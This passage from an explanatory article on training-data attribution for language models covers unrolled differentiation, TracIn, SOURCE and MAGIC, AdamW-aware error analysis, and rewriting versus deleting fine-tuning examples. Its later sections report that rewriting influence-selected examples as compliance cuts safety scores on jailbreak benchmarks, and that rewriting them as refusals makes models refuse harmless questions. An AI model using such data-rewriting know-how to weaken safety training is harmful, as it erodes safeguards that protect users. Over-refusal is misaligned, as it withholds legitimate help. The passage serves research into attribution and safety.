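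Better curvature estimates are a more relevant reply to Li and colleagues, because they did not test EK-FAC. EK-FAC did better than plain gradients in the reading-comprehension test by Ruis and colleagues. Removing larger groups of training examples also makes effects easier to measure, as in that test and in the experiment that removed indirect grammatical evidence, but it doesn't check the score of any single example.

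### Following the training run

Instead of relying on the finished model alone, unrolled differentiation follows the effect of an example through the training steps. Suppose a model trains for *T* steps with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts a multiple of the gradient at each step. Leaving *z* out of step *t* changes the final log-probability of a query by approximately

η(*t*) ∇*f*(θ(*T*))ᵀ [product over later steps *j* of (*I* − η(*j*)*H*(*j*))] ∇*L*(*z*, θ(*t*)),

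where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a step, and *H*(*j*) is the curvature at step *j*. The product describes how later training shrinks or preserves the change.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step multiplies the change by 0.9, so only 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% is left. In the long run, the contributions from all the steps add up to

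η + η(1 − η*h*) + η(1 − η*h*)² + … = 1/*h*,

where *h* is the curvature. This is the inverse curvature in the influence formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version, in which unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function apart from a component along directions with zero curvature. In their concrete experiment, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training.

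TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC follow the training run in different amounts of detail.

| Method | What it stores | What it calculates | Main cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Several checkpoints (saved copies of the model) | The match between query and training gradients at each checkpoint, weighted by the learning rate | New gradients for every checkpoint; ignores how later steps change an example's effect |
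| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from different segments of training | An approximate version of the product, treating gradients and curvature as constant within each segment | A curvature estimate and training gradients for every segment |
| MAGIC | Saved training states and the exact order of the data | The derivative through the actual steps, recomputed backwards from the saved states | A backward pass through the whole run for each query |

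MAGIC can score all the training examples in one backward pass, but the scores apply to retraining with the same starting values and data order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that unrolled differentiation usually predicts retraining better than influence functions do, but requires more computation. For a large language model, repeating the whole pretraining run for each query would remove much of the benefit of avoiding retraining.

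### Errors that build up over training

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured where these calculations go wrong. The test leaves an example out of one training step and keeps the rest of the run the same, so ordinary run-to-run variation doesn't hide the effect.

The largest correctable error came from using a formula for the wrong optimizer. Existing methods assume SGD, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which averages gradients over recent steps and divides each parameter's update by an estimate of its usual gradient size. Leaving out an example changes both the average and the estimate, which alters later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that includes this effect. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes.

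| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction fine-tuning | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

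Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate, because larger steps depart further from a straight line, and with the number of training steps left, because errors accumulate. Rounding and other hardware effects contributed little.

The method is therefore least accurate for text that a model saw early in a long run. This seriously limits its use for pretraining, where a model may learn common facts long before the end. When Deng and colleagues used the scores to select training data, looking only a few steps ahead often worked at least as well as following the run to its end.

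### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Removing a training example or giving it more weight tests what the model learns from its existing text. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared both changes with replacing the example's response.

The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction examples. They studied abstention, meaning declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC and 300 such questions, they ranked the training examples by estimated effect on abstention. They took the 1,600 highest-ranked examples, which should encourage it, and the 1,600 lowest-ranked, which should discourage it. For each group, they tested four changes separately: deleting the examples, doubling their weight, and replacing the responses with statements of either uncertainty or willingness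 to answer. They retrained from the same starting model each time, with the data in a fixed order.

Deletion and upweighting had weak, unstable effects throughout training. Deleting examples that should discourage abstention did not reliably increase abstention, and some changes had the opposite of the predicted effect. Neither trying other weights nor changing the number of examples to 800 or 3,200 produced a consistent pattern.

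Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model abstained on after training on the rewritten statements of uncertainty.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-ranked rewritten | Lowest-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
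| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the highest-ranked examples often produced a large early increase that later shrank. The effect of rewriting the lowest-ranked examples often grew more slowly but was larger by the end, though not for Gemma. The models also declined more questions they could have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after the researchers rewrote the lowest-ranked examples.

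Many examples at both ends of the ranking involved questions without reliable answers. One low-ranked example contains a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original response compares them confidently. Choosing which examples to rewrite by the absolute size of their scores worked about as well as taking the sign into account. The scores therefore seem better at finding examples relevant to abstention than at predicting whether the original text encourages or discourages it.

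### Why rewriting can work when deletion does not

Deleting an example removes its contribution to training, while rewriting it also adds a new contribution, which can be much larger if the model assigns the new response a low probability. In the first-order formula, deletion changes the training signal by −*s* and rewriting changes it by *s*(new) − *s*(old).

Redundancy makes the difference between deleting and rewriting sequences larger. In the one-parameter model, 100 sequences pull θ towards 1 and a penalty pulls it towards 0. Deleting ten sequences lowers θ from 0.990 to 0.989, because the other 90 still hold it near 1. Rewriting those ten to pull towards −1 lowers θ to 0.792, because they then counteract the other 90.

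A large effect from rewriting an example therefore does not show that the original example had a large effect. In this model, rewriting any ten sequences would work equally well. Luo and colleagues' comparison with random examples is the useful evidence, because it shows that influence scores can identify the examples where new responses will have the most effect.

The advantage over random examples was less consistent for safety. The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of dangerous requests. The table gives the model's score on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a safety test on which a higher score is safer. The model trained on the original data scored 0.792.

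| Change | Highest-ranked examples | Lowest-ranked examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Choosing examples by influence score helped when they were rewritten as refusals, but rewriting random examples as compliance did almost as much harm as rewriting the highest-ranked ones. The choice of examples mattered more on HarmBench, another safety test, where rewriting the highest-ranked examples as compliance reduced the score from 0.841 to 0.416 and rewriting random ones reduced it to 0.631. Rewriting the highest-ranked examples as refusals also halved the score on a test of whether the model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

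### Which stage of training the tests cover

Li and colleagues and Luo and colleagues changed only fine-tuning data. Their models were already pretrained, so removing fine-tuning examples could leave much of the relevant knowledge or behaviour in place. This may explain why Luo and colleagues saw little effect from deleting 2.5% of the data, while removing the same share of a pretraining corpus clearly damaged the grammar study's small models, which had no earlier training.

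Basu and colleagues studied image classifiers and other small networks, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran their many-run tests on networks small enough to retrain hundreds of times. Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment is closer to language-model pretraining, but they continued training an existing model on a small dataset and removed examples from single steps. None of these researchers removed a top-ranked sequence and repeated the pretraining of a model with billions of parameters, so the estimated effects of single sequences on the 52-billion-parameter model have not been tested by retraining.
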